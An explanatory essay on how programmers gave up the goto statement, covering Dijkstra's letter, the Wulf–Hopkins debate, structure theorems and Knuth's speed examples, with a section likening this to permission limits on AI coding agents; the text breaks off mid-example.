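# How programmers gave up the goto statement, and what that suggests about limits on AI agents

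## What was the goto statement, and why compare it with AI agents?

The goto statement tells a computer program to jump to a labelled point elsewhere in its code, with no automatic return. In the 1960s most programs depended on it. Between 1968 and the 1980s programmers largely gave it up, although no law forbade it and many languages still offered it. A few uses survive today.

This history is relevant to AI agents, systems in which a language model takes actions such as running commands or sending messages. The people who build and use agents have to decide how much an agent may do without a person's approval. Programmers restricted goto even though it worked, and they did it mostly by persuading one another.

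### One task, written twice

A program is a list of instructions, called statements, which a computer normally carries out from top to bottom. Control flow is the order in which it carries them out. A label is a name or number given to a statement so that other statements can refer to it, and a jump makes the computer continue from a labeled statement instead of the next one.

Suppose a shopkeeper types in the day's sales one by one and types a zero to finish. The program should print the total and the number of sales. Here it is in the style of BASIC, a language from 1964 in which the line numbers double as labels:

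```
10 LET TOTAL = 0
20 LET COUNT = 0
30 INPUT N
40 IF N = 0 THEN GOTO 80
50 LET TOTAL = TOTAL + N
60 LET COUNT = COUNT + 1
70 GOTO 30
80 PRINT TOTAL
90 PRINT COUNT
```

If the shopkeeper types 5, 3 and 0, the computer adds the 5, counts one sale, and jumps from line 70 back to line 30 for the next number. It does the same with the 3. When it reads the 0, it jumps from line 40 ahead to line 80 and prints the total, 8, and the number of sales, 2.

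The same task with a loop looks like this:

```
total = 0
count = 0
read n
while n is not 0
    total = total + n
    count = count + 1
    read n
end while
print total
print count
```

Both versions do the same work, and the machine ends up jumping in both. They differ in what a reader can take for granted. The "while" line announces that the indented lines repeat, and on what condition, and the only way into those lines is through the test. In the first version nothing prevents a line 500, far down the program, from reading GOTO 60. That jump would raise the count without adding a sale. Anyone who wants to be sure of line 60 has to search the whole program for jumps that lead there. (The loop has a small cost of its own: "read n" appears twice, because the test needs a number before the first pass.)

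In a nine-line program, the search takes seconds, but it quickly gets harder. *Go To Statement Considered Harmful*, a course page from Aalto University, gives an example of a ten-line program that prints three steps in the right order. The steps appear in the code in the order two, one, three, and the reader has to follow five gotos to find out what happens. Programmers call code like this spaghetti code.

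Structured programming, in the narrow sense, means building programs from nested blocks of three kinds: sequence, choice and repetition. Each block has one way in and one way out. In his 1972 paper *A Case Against the GOTO*, William Wulf pointed out that a loop is a restricted backward jump. An early exit is a restricted forward jump, since it can only leave the loop, block or procedure around it. Wulf called such forms "less general, and less dangerous" than goto. The proposal was therefore to keep jumps but let programmers use them only through forms that limit where they can go.

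The term also has a wider sense, a way of designing programs. Wulf illustrates it with a program that prints an index. The programmer first writes the whole job as one line, "print the index", then replaces that line with three (generate the entries, sort them, print them), and keeps breaking up lines until every line is something the language can do. Each step leaves only a little to check, and the finished program consists of nested blocks. Harlan Mills, an IBM engineer who had championed the method, complained in a retrospective, *Structured Programming* (1986), that popular accounts dwelt on the surface features and left out the mathematical discipline, which Mills thought was the larger part of the benefit. Donald Knuth and Robert Floyd had made the related point in *Notes on Avoiding GO TO Statements* (1970) that a programmer can mechanically turn every labelled statement into a procedure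 and every jump into a call, and the program may be no easier to follow.

### Why programmers relied on it

A primitive is a basic operation in a language or system that programmers use to build everything else. The jump was a primitive on the machines of the 1950s because the processor had an instruction for it, but none for "repeat until". People who wrote machine code by hand thought in jumps, and the first widely used languages also relied on them.

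FORTRAN, IBM's language for scientific calculation, is the clearest example. Its manual (IBM, 1956) lists 15 control statements, nine of which send execution to a numbered statement. Programmers usually made a choice with a three-way jump. For example, IF (A-B) 10, 20, 30 continues at statement 10 if A-B is negative, 20 if it is zero and 30 if it is positive. A programmer could not write "if this holds, carry out the following lines". The DO statement provided a loop, but it only counted from one number to another. To stop when something happened, such as a zero among the sales, the programmer needed a jump.

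The same manual already restricted the jump by forbidding programs to enter the middle of a DO loop from outside it. The only exception was for a program that had left the loop temporarily without changing its counters. The rule seems to have caused no controversy, presumably because a loop entered halfway has no sensible count.

COBOL, the main language for business, was not much better supplied with alternatives to goto. Martin Hopkins, in *A Case for the GOTO*, also from 1972, called COBOL and FORTRAN "our most popular languages" and considered goto a practical necessity in both. Hopkins was defending goto, but even Wulf, who argued against it, conceded that nobody should expect simply deleting it from FORTRAN to produce a convenient language.

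ALGOL 60, which an international committee published in 1960, offered an alternative. It had blocks, conditional statements and loops, though it also had a go to statement. It had far fewer users than FORTRAN, and even programmers who moved to similar languages did not always change how they wrote. In *Programming With(out) the GOTO*, a short history that appeared during the controversy, B. M. Leavenworth described programmers who could now put a whole block after a condition but still wrote "if this, go to that label" out of habit. Leavenworth blamed FORTRAN's three-way IF, which had "probably corrupted a generation of programmers".

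Hardware and working conditions also encouraged programmers to use goto. A jump took one instruction, while a procedure call had to save a return address and perhaps pass values, which mattered on a machine with a few kilobytes of memory. Programmers handed in their work on punched cards and waited hours or days for the printout. Aalto University describes a repair that suited this routine, in which the programmer replaced one card with a goto, put the corrected lines on new cards at the end of the deck, and added a goto back at the end. This was quick, but each repair made the program a little harder to read.

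Programmers also took pride in using goto. Mills recalled that arbitrary branching "was at the heart of programming ingenuity and creativity", and that loops and conditionals looked like a pale imitation. By his account, programmers had regarded their work as private puzzle-solving, and they met the proposal to prohibit goto with "You must be kidding!" Mills was on the winning side and was writing some fifteen years later, so his contrast between before and after may be sharper than it felt at the time. Still, his account fits what Leavenworth wrote during the debate, which described goto as one of the "pillars of practical programming".

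### From the first doubts to the language standards

The main dates are these.

- 1959: At a meeting in Copenhagen to prepare ALGOL, Heinz Zemanek doubts whether goto deserves the same standing as the assignment statement, which stores a value. Few people take the remark up.
- 1960: ALGOL 60 appears. At about the same time Val Schorre, according to Leavenworth, begins planning programs as indented outlines with nested flow, and codes them from the outline.
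- 1965: The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra tells an international congress that good programmers use fewer gotos.
- 1966: Corrado Böhm and Giuseppe Jacopini prove that sequence, choice and repetition are enough to express any program that a flow chart can describe, if the programmer may add variables.
- 1968: The journal *Communications of the ACM* prints a letter from Dijkstra under the title "Go To Statement Considered Harmful". In the typescript, Dijkstra, in *A Case against the GO TO Statement*, calls goto "just too primitive" and wants it out of every language above machine code, on the ground that people understand a fixed text much better than a process unfolding in time.
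- 1972: Hopkins and Wulf argue for and against goto at the annual conference of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) in Boston.
- 1974: Knuth publishes "Structured Programming with go to Statements", a long examination of cases that finds some gotos worth keeping.
- 1978 onwards: The standards catch up. FORTRAN gains a block form of if-then-else in 1978, and COBOL gains explicit endings for its blocks in 1985. Java, which Sun Microsystems announced in 1995, reserves the word goto and gives it no function.

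The two sides of the 1972 debate were closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Hopkins agreed that most programs contained far too many gotos, and accepted that a project might restrict them or a teacher might keep beginners from using them. Wulf agreed that some gotos were harmless. They disagreed about whether a language should still include the statement for programmers who wanted it after trying everything else. That question was narrower than whether to use goto freely, and programmers could change their habits while the question of language design stayed open.

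The public argument over goto ended before ordinary programming practice had fully changed. Mills put the end of the argument in the mid-1970s. *Knuth on go to* (Steve, 2009), a post on a blog of MathWorks, the company that makes MATLAB, recalls the transition as "pretty much a done deal" by 1982, when its author learned FORTRAN as a first-year engineering student. This is one student's memory of one university. Mills thought in 1986 that most FORTRAN and COBOL programming still did not get the full benefit of structured methods, even though both languages had by then changed to allow them.

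### Agents, permissions and norms

A language model is a program, trained on a very large amount of text, that on its own can only produce text in response to text. An AI agent is a system in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions to reach a goal, based on the results of earlier actions. Ordinary software around the model treats certain outputs as requests, carries them out and feeds the results back to the model. A tool call is a request to act outside the model, for example to run a command, read a file or send a message.

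Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, works this way. Suppose a programmer asks it to fix a failing test. The model might first output a tool call to run the test. The surrounding software runs it and returns the error message. The model's next tool calls open the file mentioned in the message, change a line, and run the test again. If the test passes, the model briefly summarizes the repair and stops. The programmer set the goal, but nobody specified the sequence of steps in advance.

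A permission is a rule for which tool calls run freely, which need a person's approval and which the software refuses. The same programmer might let the agent read anything in the project folder, require approval before it runs a command, and block it from opening a file of passwords.

A norm is a shared expectation about what practitioners should do. People uphold it through approval and criticism, and sometimes they later write it into tools or rules. "Avoid goto" began as a norm. A programmer in 1975 could write as many gotos as FORTRAN allowed and risk only disapproval from colleagues or a supervisor. Java programmers cannot use goto because the language leaves it out. Permissions are similar in that they work whether or not the user agrees with them at the time. But somebody has to choose to set them, and to leave them on when they slow the work down, and persuasion can influence that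 choice much as it influenced programming style.

The question is when a field can be persuaded to give up a powerful primitive, and whether the answer carries over to agents. The comparison still has to be tested, and people already disagree about its starting point. Someone who thinks agents have too much freedom can say that an agent with a command line is like a program full of gotos, because it can get from anywhere to anywhere and a person reading along cannot easily tell what it may do next. Someone who disagrees can answer that this generality is the reason for having an agent at all, and that the trouble comes from particular careless uses. Hopkins said something similar about goto and was partly right.

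The two cases also differ in substance. A reader can find every goto in a program's text before the program runs, but an agent's next tool call does not exist until the model produces it. Programmers also had a theorem showing that they would lose no computing power by giving up goto. No comparable proof covers the work that people give to agents, so a limit on an agent may prevent it from doing some of that work.

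The comparison also has to cover two different situations. With everyday agent software, a programmer or an employer can tighten the permissions right away and see what is lost. With the most powerful AI capabilities, a small number of competing companies and their governments decide. Dijkstra's readers could each try his advice in their next program without waiting for a rival to do the same.

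## What did the critics say was wrong with goto?

Dijkstra's letter of March 1968, barely two pages long, mostly argues that when a program can jump anywhere, nobody can usefully describe how far it has got. Four years later Wulf argued that unrestricted jumps also prevent programmers from checking a program one part at a time. He added that compilers do a better job without goto, but both men were concerned mainly with the people who had to understand the programs.

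### The text and the process

Dijkstra began by remarking that a programmer's work ends with a text, but that the text matters only because of the series of actions it makes the machine carry out. He added that people are better at grasping fixed relations than at picturing a process that unfolds in time. The shopkeeper's BASIC program, for example, has nine lines but takes 5,006 steps to add up a thousand sales.

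Dijkstra concluded that programmers should keep a program's text as close as they can to the process it produces, so that a reader can tell from the page what the machine will do. His argument depends heavily on his remark about human minds, for which he offered no evidence beyond an appeal to "wise programmers aware of our limitations".

Someone who stops a program at an arbitrary moment must record how far it got in order to run it again to exactly the same point. If the program is a plain list of statements, they need to record only a place in the text, between the last statement executed and the next one. Dijkstra called this a textual index. It is still enough when the program contains choices such as if-then-else.

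Procedures make it harder to record where a program is in its execution. If a program calls the same procedure from two places, a position inside the procedure could belong to either call, so the record must also include where the call came from. When procedures call other procedures, the record becomes a list of positions, one for each call still in progress.

Inside a loop, the position in the program text isn't enough to identify a point in the execution, because the same line can run many times. Dijkstra therefore added a counter for the current pass, which he called a dynamic index. Leroy (2024), in *The birth of control structures*, a lecture at the Collège de France, gives an example with one loop inside another. Execution is in the branch for y equal to zero, and two counters show that it is on the second pass of the outer loop and the fifth pass of the inner one. The position and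 the two counters together identify the point.

Dijkstra noted that a language doesn't strictly need loops, because a procedure that calls itself can do the same thing. He kept them because machines run them easily and people can reason about them by induction. If a statement is true before the first pass, and every pass keeps it true, it is true after any number of passes.

It mattered most to Dijkstra that the programmer cannot set these positions and counters. The program's text and the course of the run determine them. He called them independent coordinates, and they give the reader a fixed frame for interpreting the variables, which the program keeps changing.

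### Counting people in a room

A reader needs such a frame because the meaning of a variable depends on where the program is. Dijkstra's example is a program that counts people as they enter an empty room. As code, it might look like this:

```
1  n = 0
2  while more people are expected
3      wait until someone enters
4      n = n + 1
5  end while
```

Between lines 3 and 4, a person has come in but n has not yet gone up, so n is one less than the number of people in the room. On the seventh pass, for example, seven people are inside and n is 6. The two numbers are equal at every other point after line 1. A reader can work this out from the program's text, and it holds for every run.

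Now suppose the program also has two jumps. One, between lines 3 and 4, sometimes goes back to line 3 before n has gone up. The other, far away in the program, goes to line 4 when nobody has just entered. When line 4 is about to run, n may be one too low, several too low, or correct, and we can no longer tell which from the position in the text. The pass number doesn't help either, because an execution that has jumped into the middle of a loop isn't on any particular pass.

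A programmer might try to fix this by adding a variable that records which jump the program took. Dijkstra rejected this fix as circular, because the reader has to know where the program is to interpret that variable too.

However many jumps a program makes, the number of steps since it started can still serve as a coordinate. It identifies every moment uniquely, but Dijkstra called it "utterly unhelpful". In the loop as first written, if the test, the wait and the addition each take one step, n is one too low after steps 3, 6, 9 and so on. With the two jumps added, those steps differ from run to run, and the reader can find them only by following the run.

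A single jump can mislead a reader. In Leroy's example, the first branch of the inner loop runs when x is zero, and the last branch, which runs when neither x nor y is zero, contains a jump into the first. Anyone reading the first branch would assume that x is zero there, but it may not be if the program got there by the jump.

Dijkstra aimed this argument at the "unbridled use" of goto, and it is weaker against some uses than others. The two jumps in the shopkeeper's program form a loop, and a reader who recognizes it can count its passes after checking that no other jump leads into it. The argument therefore supports restricting jumps. To justify abolishing goto, Dijkstra relied on a judgement about programmers, that goto is "too much an invitation to make a mess of one's program".

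### What Dijkstra asked for, and on what evidence

Dijkstra wanted goto removed from every language above machine code, but he did not claim that the usual conditionals, loops and procedures would meet every need. Languages might add other forms, such as "abortion clauses", presumably ways to abandon a piece of work partway. Any new form had to let readers still describe the progress of the process in coordinates outside the programmer's control. An early exit from a loop meets this requirement because, once execution leaves the loop, the loop's counter is no longer needed and the position after the loop is enough to describe the progress.

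Dijkstra also warned against mechanically removing gotos from existing programs. He wrote that Jacopini seemed to have proved goto logically unnecessary, but that nobody could expect the converted flow chart to be clearer than the original. By this standard, having few gotos does not make a program good. The warning is in the printed letter but not in the surviving typescript in his archive, so he may have added it late.

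The letter's opening sentence is easier to attack. In it, Dijkstra reports an "observation" that the quality of programmers falls as the density of gotos in their programs rises, but he doesn't say who observed this or how. The observation goes back to his 1965 talk *Programming Considered as a Human Activity*, in which he said that two managers of programming departments had each told him this unprompted. They came from different countries, and one worked mainly on scientific programs and the other on commercial ones. Dijkstra reported no measurements and didn't say how the managers judged quality.

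Even if the managers were right, the cause is unclear. Good programmers may plan their work better and so need fewer jumps, in which case forbidding goto would do little for weaker ones. Dijkstra tried the change himself, writing several programs both in ALGOL 60 and in a modified version without goto. The versions without goto were harder to write, because he was so used to jumping, but every one was shorter and clearer. This is one expert's judgment of his own programs, again without figures. The coordinate argument does not depend on any of this evidence.

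### Earlier doubts, and the editor's title

Dijkstra wrote that the complaint about goto was "far from new". He blamed himself a little for not following up Zemanek's 1959 remark, and he acknowledged the influence of two British computer scientists, Peter Landin and Christopher Strachey. Landin had gone further than Dijkstra. Leavenworth recounts that in 1966 Landin argued for programming without goto, assignment or any explicit order of steps. His language, ISWIM, still let programmers use something like labels, and he admitted that the hardest uses to remove were those that dealt with failure.

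Dijkstra also remembered reading a recommendation to keep goto only for "alarm exits". He could not trace it but thought it came from the British computer scientist Tony Hoare. In 1966, Hoare and the Swiss language designer Niklaus Wirth had proposed a case statement, which selects one of several actions by number. They proposed it partly because it showed the course of a program more clearly than jumps did and needed fewer labels.

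Others had reached similar views from practice. Leroy quotes the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur, who wrote in 1963 that a goto leading backwards is surprisingly often really a loop, and that the algorithm becomes clearer when it is written as one. Schorre, who had planned his programs as indented outlines since 1960, reported that he had never needed to depart from the outline form to include a jump, and that everyone liked the outlines better than flow charts.

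In his 1965 talk, Dijkstra made a different argument, about whether a program ever stops. No general method can decide this for every program, so programmers have to convince themselves by inspecting the code. Dijkstra pointed out that without goto, a program can run forever only if a loop never ends or procedures keep calling themselves. With goto, programmers have many more possibilities to check.

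In the same talk, Dijkstra recalled that early machines let a program rewrite its own instructions as it ran, a freedom programmers were already giving up. He held it largely responsible for the obscurity of machine code, though for years people had considered it one of the design's essential virtues. He added that every compiler he knew for the newer algebraic languages produced programs that did not change their own instructions.

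In *What led to "Notes on Structured Programming"*, Dijkstra (2001) recalled that he had submitted a paper called "A case against the goto statement". To publish it sooner, the editor turned it into a letter and gave it the famous title, which was "of his own invention". The editor was Wirth, who had already criticized jumps in the 1966 paper with Hoare. Dijkstra regretted that many people who later cited the letter had read only the title, which leaves out his allowance for new clauses and his warning about removing gotos mechanically.

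### Wulf's argument from parts

By 1972 the objection that goto made programs hard to follow was familiar, but Wulf thought it "somewhat weak" as a reason for abolishing the statement. Programmers could use goto to build a "rat's nest", but they could also use it well, and a rule against the bad uses might be enough. He drew a better reason from how he thought people should build large programs.

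Wulf wrote that most of the big systems of the previous decade had arrived late, performed worse than expected and contained many bugs. Testing could find errors but could not show that none remained, because large programs have too many cases to try them all. He thought programmers would eventually have to prove their programs correct. Since automatic proof was far from practical, he favoured the stepwise method of his index example, in which a simple argument at each step is enough to show that the program is correct.

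In 1965 Dijkstra described a condition he called non-interference. A programmer must be able to rely on a part of a program by knowing only what it does, without looking inside it or at what surrounds it. Wulf turned this into a rule about control flow. For a part to behave the same wherever it is placed, execution should enter it at one point and leave it at one point, as in the nested blocks of structured programming.

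Wulf also gave a way to check a program's shape. A programmer draws the program as a flow chart, then repeatedly substitutes one box for any straight sequence of boxes, any simple loop, or any choice between branches whose paths rejoin. Wulf called the program "goto-less" if this reduced the whole chart to a single box, even if the code contained goto statements.

The shopkeeper's BASIC program passes if a loop may have its test in the middle. Lines 50 and 60 become one box, and the loop from line 30 to line 70 becomes another, leaving a straight sequence. A stray GOTO 60 at line 500 would give the loop a second entrance, and the chart would no longer shrink to one box. To check the loop, a reader would then also need to know what the program was doing at line 500.

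Wulf argued that a rule allowing only gotos that preserve one entrance and one exit for each part of a program allows only loops and choices, so a language might as well provide those directly and drop goto. That follows only if programmers need exactly this structure, and Wulf himself did not hold to it strictly. Bliss, the language he had helped design, had no goto but had an early exit, which gives an inner loop a second way out. The labelled block around the loop still has one entrance and one exit, so a programmer can check that block as a unit.

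### Proving programs that jump

In 1969 Hoare had published rules for proving programs correct, which can be used to describe the problem with jumps more precisely. The basic statement, P {Q} R, means that if condition P is true before the program piece Q runs, and Q finishes, then R is true afterwards. In the room example, if n is one less than the number of people before "n = n + 1" runs, the two are equal afterwards. A proof of a longer program chains these statements together, so that the result of each piece is the starting condition of the next.

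A goto breaks the chain, because the next statement in the text is not the next one to run. Clint and Hoare (1972), in *Program Proving*, dealt with this by attaching a condition to each label. The condition must be true before every jump to that label. What may the prover assume just after the jump, at the following line? Anything at all, even a contradiction, since execution never arrives there from the jump. For a block with body Q and a label L, where L has condition C and is followed by its own statements S, the rule is roughly this:

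```
if    C {S} R1
and   P {Q} R2, given the assumption  C {go to L} false
then  P {the whole block} R1 or R2
```

Clint and Hoare's main example is a program that searches a sorted list for a number by repeatedly halving the range where it could be. If the number is missing, the program jumps to an error label. The condition at that label is that the number is not in the list, so the proof has to establish this before the jump. Clint and Hoare noted that if they had required no condition at the label, the proof would have been trivial and useless, because a program that always jumped to the error label would also have passed.

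Programmers can reason rigorously about some jumps. Clint and Hoare agreed with Dijkstra that most programs are clearer without jumps, but they defended those that return an answer already found or abandon a problem that has no solution. These jumps only lead outwards, and proofs about them were not very difficult.

The difficulty grows as jumps become less restricted. With an ordinary label in the middle of a block, the prover has to carry the label's condition through the code on both sides of it. With several labels, the rule becomes much more complicated unless the language forbids backward jumps. Each piece of code then depends on conditions attached to other places in the program, the dependence on context that Wulf wanted to avoid. Jumps into the middle of a structure, such as one branch of a conditional, are even worse. Clint and Hoare were pleased that some recent languages had disallowed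 them. IBM's manual had already disallowed most jumps into FORTRAN's loops in 1956.

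## Could programmers do without goto, and at what cost?

Programmers can always do without goto, as Böhm and Jacopini proved in 1966. Their theorem did not establish whether the rewritten programs would be readable or fast. That depended on what replaced goto, and much of the technical argument in the early 1970s was about what the replacement should be.

### The theorem, worked on a small program

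A flow chart consists of boxes joined by arrows. Some boxes carry out an action and have one arrow leading out, while others test a condition and have two. Böhm and Jacopini proved that for any flow chart there is another that computes the same result using only sequence, choice and repetition. The new chart keeps the boxes of the old one and adds a few that store a true-or-false value, test the latest stored value, or discard it.

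Textbooks often give a simpler construction, which needs only one loop and one extra variable. Leroy points out that many authors credit it to Böhm and Jacopini, although it comes from a 1967 letter by D. C. Cooper. It is easy to try on the shopkeeper's BASIC program, which adds up sales until someone types a zero. First, number the boxes of the flow chart and write down which box follows each one, with 0 for the end of the program:

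1. Set the total and the count to zero. Next: 2.
2. Read n. Next: 3.
3. Test whether n is zero. Next: 5 if it is, 4 if not.
4. Add n to the total and 1 to the count. Next: 2.
5. Print the total and the count. Next: 0.

Then add a variable that holds the number of the next box, and put everything inside one loop:

```
next = 1
while next is not 0
    if next = 1
        total = 0
        count = 0
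        next = 2
    else if next = 2
        read n
        next = 3
    else if next = 3
        if n = 0 then next = 5 else next = 4
    else if next = 4
        total = total + n
        count = count + 1
        next = 2
    else if next = 5
        print total
        print count
        next = 0
    end if
end while
```

If the shopkeeper types 5, 3 and 0, the variable takes the values 1, 2, 3, 4, 2, 3, 4, 2, 3, 5 and finally 0, and the program prints 8 and 2 as before. The same method works for a flow chart of any size.

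The new program has no goto, but it is no clearer. The line "next = 2" does what GOTO 30 did. To find out when box 4 runs, a reader has to search for every line that stores a 4 in "next", just as in the BASIC version they had to search for jumps. The layout no longer shows the loop that reads, tests and adds, and the five cases could appear in any order. Dijkstra's coordinates don't help either. The program has one loop, and its pass counter only counts the boxes executed since the start, which is close to the step count he dismissed. To learn more, the reader has to look at "next", which the program itself keeps changing.

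People on both sides of the debate accepted this. Wulf wrote that such constructions destroy the loop structure of the original, and compared them to what Alan Perlis called the "Turing Tarpit", where everything is possible but nothing is easy. Hopkins expected the method to make a large program less readable, and added that nobody seemed to be recommending it.

### When a program needs an extra variable

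The conversion relied on a new variable. It was harder to determine whether programmers could avoid goto without adding one, and the answer depends on how many exits a loop has.

Suppose the shopkeeper also keeps a list of n product codes and a tally of how often each has sold. When a product with code x is sold, the program looks for x in the list, adds it if it is missing, and raises its tally by one:

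```
    for i = 1 to n
        if code[i] = x then goto found
    end for
    n = n + 1
    i = n
    code[i] = x
    sold[i] = 0
found:
    sold[i] = sold[i] + 1
```

The loop can end because the list runs out or because the program finds x, and the program continues at a different line in each case. Knuth and Floyd studied almost the same program in *Notes on Avoiding GO TO Statements*, and wrote that its goto was not obviously "all that unsightly". They proved that no flow chart made only of sequences, conditionals and simple loops carries out exactly the same steps as that program.

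A simple loop has one test that decides whether to go round again. If that test sends the program round, the program must later get the opposite result from the same test to leave the loop. Neither test in the search behaves like this. If x is in the list, the program stops at the match without ever finding that the list has run out. If x is missing, no match is ever found, and the program stops because the list has run out.

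Knuth and Floyd admitted that this proof was a little too quick, because a programmer can join the two tests:

```
i = 1
while i <= n and code[i] is not x
    i = i + 1
end while
```

This version needs no goto and no new variable, but after the loop the program has to test again whether i is greater than n to determine why the loop ended. To rule out this kind of rewrite, they put another action between the two tests so that a programmer could no longer combine them, and the proof then held.

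In *The Translation of 'Go To' Programs to 'While' Programs*, Ashcroft and Manna (1971) required a rewritten program to produce the same final results, but not to take exactly the same steps. They proved that some flow charts still can't be rewritten without an extra variable. Their counter-example works through a string of letters, erasing one at each step. The letter at the front determines the operation after next, but the program has erased it by then. In the flow chart, different letters lead to different boxes, so the current box shows which letter was erased. A program made of simple loops keeps returning to the same test whichever letter came before, so it needs an extra variable to store the letter.

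Ashcroft and Manna considered the last loop in such a program. After that loop ends, the program can perform only a limited number of further operations. But they showed that for any limit, some input would leave more work than that still to do.

The computer scientist Rao Kosaraju found the general rule, which Ledgard (1974) reports in *A Genealogy of Control Structures*. A programmer can convert a flow chart into simple loops and conditionals without adding variables or actions only if the chart has no loop with two distinct exits. If the chart has no loops, copying some of its boxes is enough to convert it. Copying fails for a loop with two exits because the number of different paths through the loop is unlimited.

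An extra variable is usually a minor drawback. Ashcroft and Manna gave two general methods for removing goto by adding variables. One saves old values the program will need later, and the other uses true-or-false variables to record which way the program went. The second method leaves existing while loops unchanged, so the result still resembles the original. The first copies parts of the program, which can make it grow exponentially. Ashcroft and Manna declined to discuss whether the converted programs were better than the originals.

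### The loop and a half

Even a loop with only one exit can be awkward if the exit is in the middle. This is why the structured version of the shopkeeper's sales program contained "read n" twice. Programmers call such a loop a loop and a half. If a language allows the test only at the top, they must either copy the first half of the loop or add a variable:

```
more = true
while more
    read n
    if n is 0
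        more = false
    else
        total = total + n
        count = count + 1
    end if
end while
```

Copying one line does little harm, but if the first half is twenty lines long, anyone who changes one copy has to remember to change the other. Knuth and Floyd thought that programmers would "certainly prefer" goto in that case, and that anyone who wanted to teach them to avoid it had to offer a richer choice of loops.

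With an early exit, the programmer needs neither the copy nor the variable:

```
loop
    read n
    exit loop if n is 0
    total = total + n
    count = count + 1
end loop
```

A reader can still count the passes, so Dijkstra's coordinates survive.

Early exits also solve the problem of the product search, provided that they can leave a named block as well as a loop:

```
search: begin
    for i = 1 to n
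        if code[i] = x then leave search
    end for
    n = n + 1
    i = n
    code[i] = x
    sold[i] = 0
end search
sold[i] = sold[i] + 1
```

This program takes the same steps as the one with goto. Knuth and Floyd wrote something similar with a repeat-and-exit statement that Stanford had just added to its ALGOL W compiler, although their outer "loop" never repeated. They doubted that the statement could replace goto in general, because it could exit only one level at a time.

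Programmers who can exit several levels of nesting at once can do without nearly all gotos. In *Eliminating go to's while Preserving Program Structure*, Ramshaw (1988) stated that these multi-level exits can replace a program's gotos without changing its flow chart if and only if the flow chart is "reducible". Leroy explains that every loop in a reducible chart has a single entry point, and he traces the result to work that Peterson, Kasami and Tokura published in 1973. Programs that jump into the middle of a loop from outside are not reducible, but programmers can convert even these by copying some code.

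### Three years of Bliss

Wulf and his colleagues at Carnegie-Mellon University tested the idea with Bliss, their goto-free language for writing systems software. By 1972 they had used it for three years, and many people had written programs in it, including several compilers, an operating system and an interactive system for the language APL.

Bliss had the usual conditionals, a case statement and several kinds of loop. Every construct, even a loop, produced a value, so programmers often didn't need an extra variable. *Programming Without the Goto* (Wulf, 1972) shows this with a search much like the shopkeeper's. If the loop finds the item, it exits with the item's position as its value, and if it runs to the end, its value is -1. The next line only has to check whether the value is negative.

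The first version of Bliss had eight different words for early exits, such as "exitloop" and "exitblock", and the programmer could add a number to leave several levels at once. This was inconvenient because someone who later put another loop around the code also had to correct the number. The designers then brought back labels in a restricted role. A programmer names a block and writes "leave", the name, "with" and an expression. Execution goes to the end of the named block, and the expression becomes the block's value. Like any early exit, "leave" can only move execution outwards.

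Wulf reported that programmers who were used to goto went through a "rather brief and painless adaptation period", after which they did not miss it and found that the discipline simplified their work. He had been sceptical when he first read Dijkstra's letter. In the earlier of his two papers, he was convinced that productivity had risen significantly, but neither paper gives measurements or compares Bliss programmers with a similar group using another language. Wulf's account shows that people could write large and demanding programs without goto, and that at least one group liked doing so. It is weaker evidence that they worked faster, because Wulf helped design Bliss.

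Wulf explained that Bliss was convenient because its designers had studied which forms of control flow occur in real programs and had provided a construct for each. Merely deleting goto from an existing language would not have the same effect, though he thought a fairly small set of additions might be enough for ALGOL or PL/I, IBM's large general-purpose language. If a language lacks a form that programmers need, they will use goto as a "crutch" to build it. In the earlier paper, he wrote that it was "immaterial" whether a language includes goto. He cared whether the common patterns appear in a regular form that people and compilers can recognize.

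### Hopkins's defence

Hopkins accepted much of this but still wanted to keep goto. One of Hopkins's arguments used PL/I's RETURN statement, which ends a procedure at once from wherever it appears. Hopkins wrote a table search with two RETURNs, then rewrote it with a single exit, which took an extra variable and an extra test. Hopkins found the version with two RETURNs easier to read because it still ran from top to bottom. But it broke the rule of one way in and one way out, which was a main reason for avoiding goto. Anyone who accepts RETURN has therefore allowed one exception to the rule, and must explain why goto should not be another.

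One answer is that "leave" covers the remaining cases more safely, but Hopkins disagreed because he thought it made programs harder to read. When a PL/I programmer uses goto to jump out of nested loops, there is a label where execution arrives. A reader who reaches that line knows that execution may arrive from somewhere unusual and can look up where. In Bliss, the label is at the top of the block. A reader at the bottom sees only an ordinary ending, and has to look back up for the label and then find the "leave". Hopkins thought that exits through several levels were ugly and that a language should not make them look respectable.

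This is a fair criticism of Bliss's notation, but it supports changing the notation more than it supports goto. A language could require the block's name at the end as well, as in "end search" above. Someone reading a goto label also has more code to search, because the jump may come from anywhere the language permits, while a "leave" must be inside the block.

Hopkins's argument that programmers need goto to build new constructs is harder to answer. No designer can foresee every useful form of control flow, and on this view a language without goto supports only the patterns its designers already knew. PL/I had no case statement, for example, so a resourceful programmer made one with goto. Hopkins expected the best inventions to start as informal conventions, move into experimental compilers and eventually reach the standard languages.

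Translation raises a similar problem. Programmers sometimes write in one notation and have a tool convert it into another language, as with decision tables, which list combinations of conditions and the action for each. Dijkstra's argument about human readers does not apply here, because people read the table and not the translated code. Gotos in that code do no harm, and they make the translator much easier to write. The later results on early exits weaken this case for goto, because a tool can now remove the gotos by a fixed procedure. Leroy describes one such algorithm, which Norman Ramsey published in 2022.

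In other cases, nobody had time for a better design. Hopkins sympathized with a programmer who uses a goto at three in the morning to repair a program that will run only once. A supervisor could later look for the gotos and ask the programmer to justify each one. In PL/I, a program could signal an error and pass control to a block that handled it, but execution then returned to the line after the signal, which was seldom useful. To abandon the failed work, the programmer had to jump out with a goto, and Hopkins saw no very good alternative. Dijkstra's "abortion clauses" might have filled this gap, but PL/I did not have them.

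Hopkins said designers should reconsider whether to keep goto if avoiding it let programmers routinely prove programs correct. Wulf was already counting on such proofs.

### Knuth on speed

Leroy quotes Knuth's recollection of teaching an introductory course in 1969, when he could not see how to write programs without goto and kept running to Floyd's office for help. Knuth's *Structured Programming with go to Statements* (1974) works through a series of programs, removing gotos from some and adding them to others.

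The product search shows both. As first written, it makes two tests for each item, one for the end of the list and one for a match. A programmer can drop the test for the end by first placing x just after the last item, so that the search always finds it:

```
code[n+1] = x
i = 1
while code[i] is not x
    i = i + 1
end while
if i > n
    n = i
    sold[i] = 0
end if
sold[i] = sold[i] + 1
```

The trick removes the goto and makes the loop faster. *Premature optimisation* (2019), a set of reading notes on Knuth's article, points out that it works only if the program is allowed to write to the list.

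Knuth then made the loop faster still by checking two items on each pass, so that the program raises i half as often:

```
    code[n+1] = x
    i = 1
    goto test
again:
    i = i + 2
test:
    if code[i] = x then goto found
    if code[i+1] is not x then goto again
    i = i + 1
found:
```

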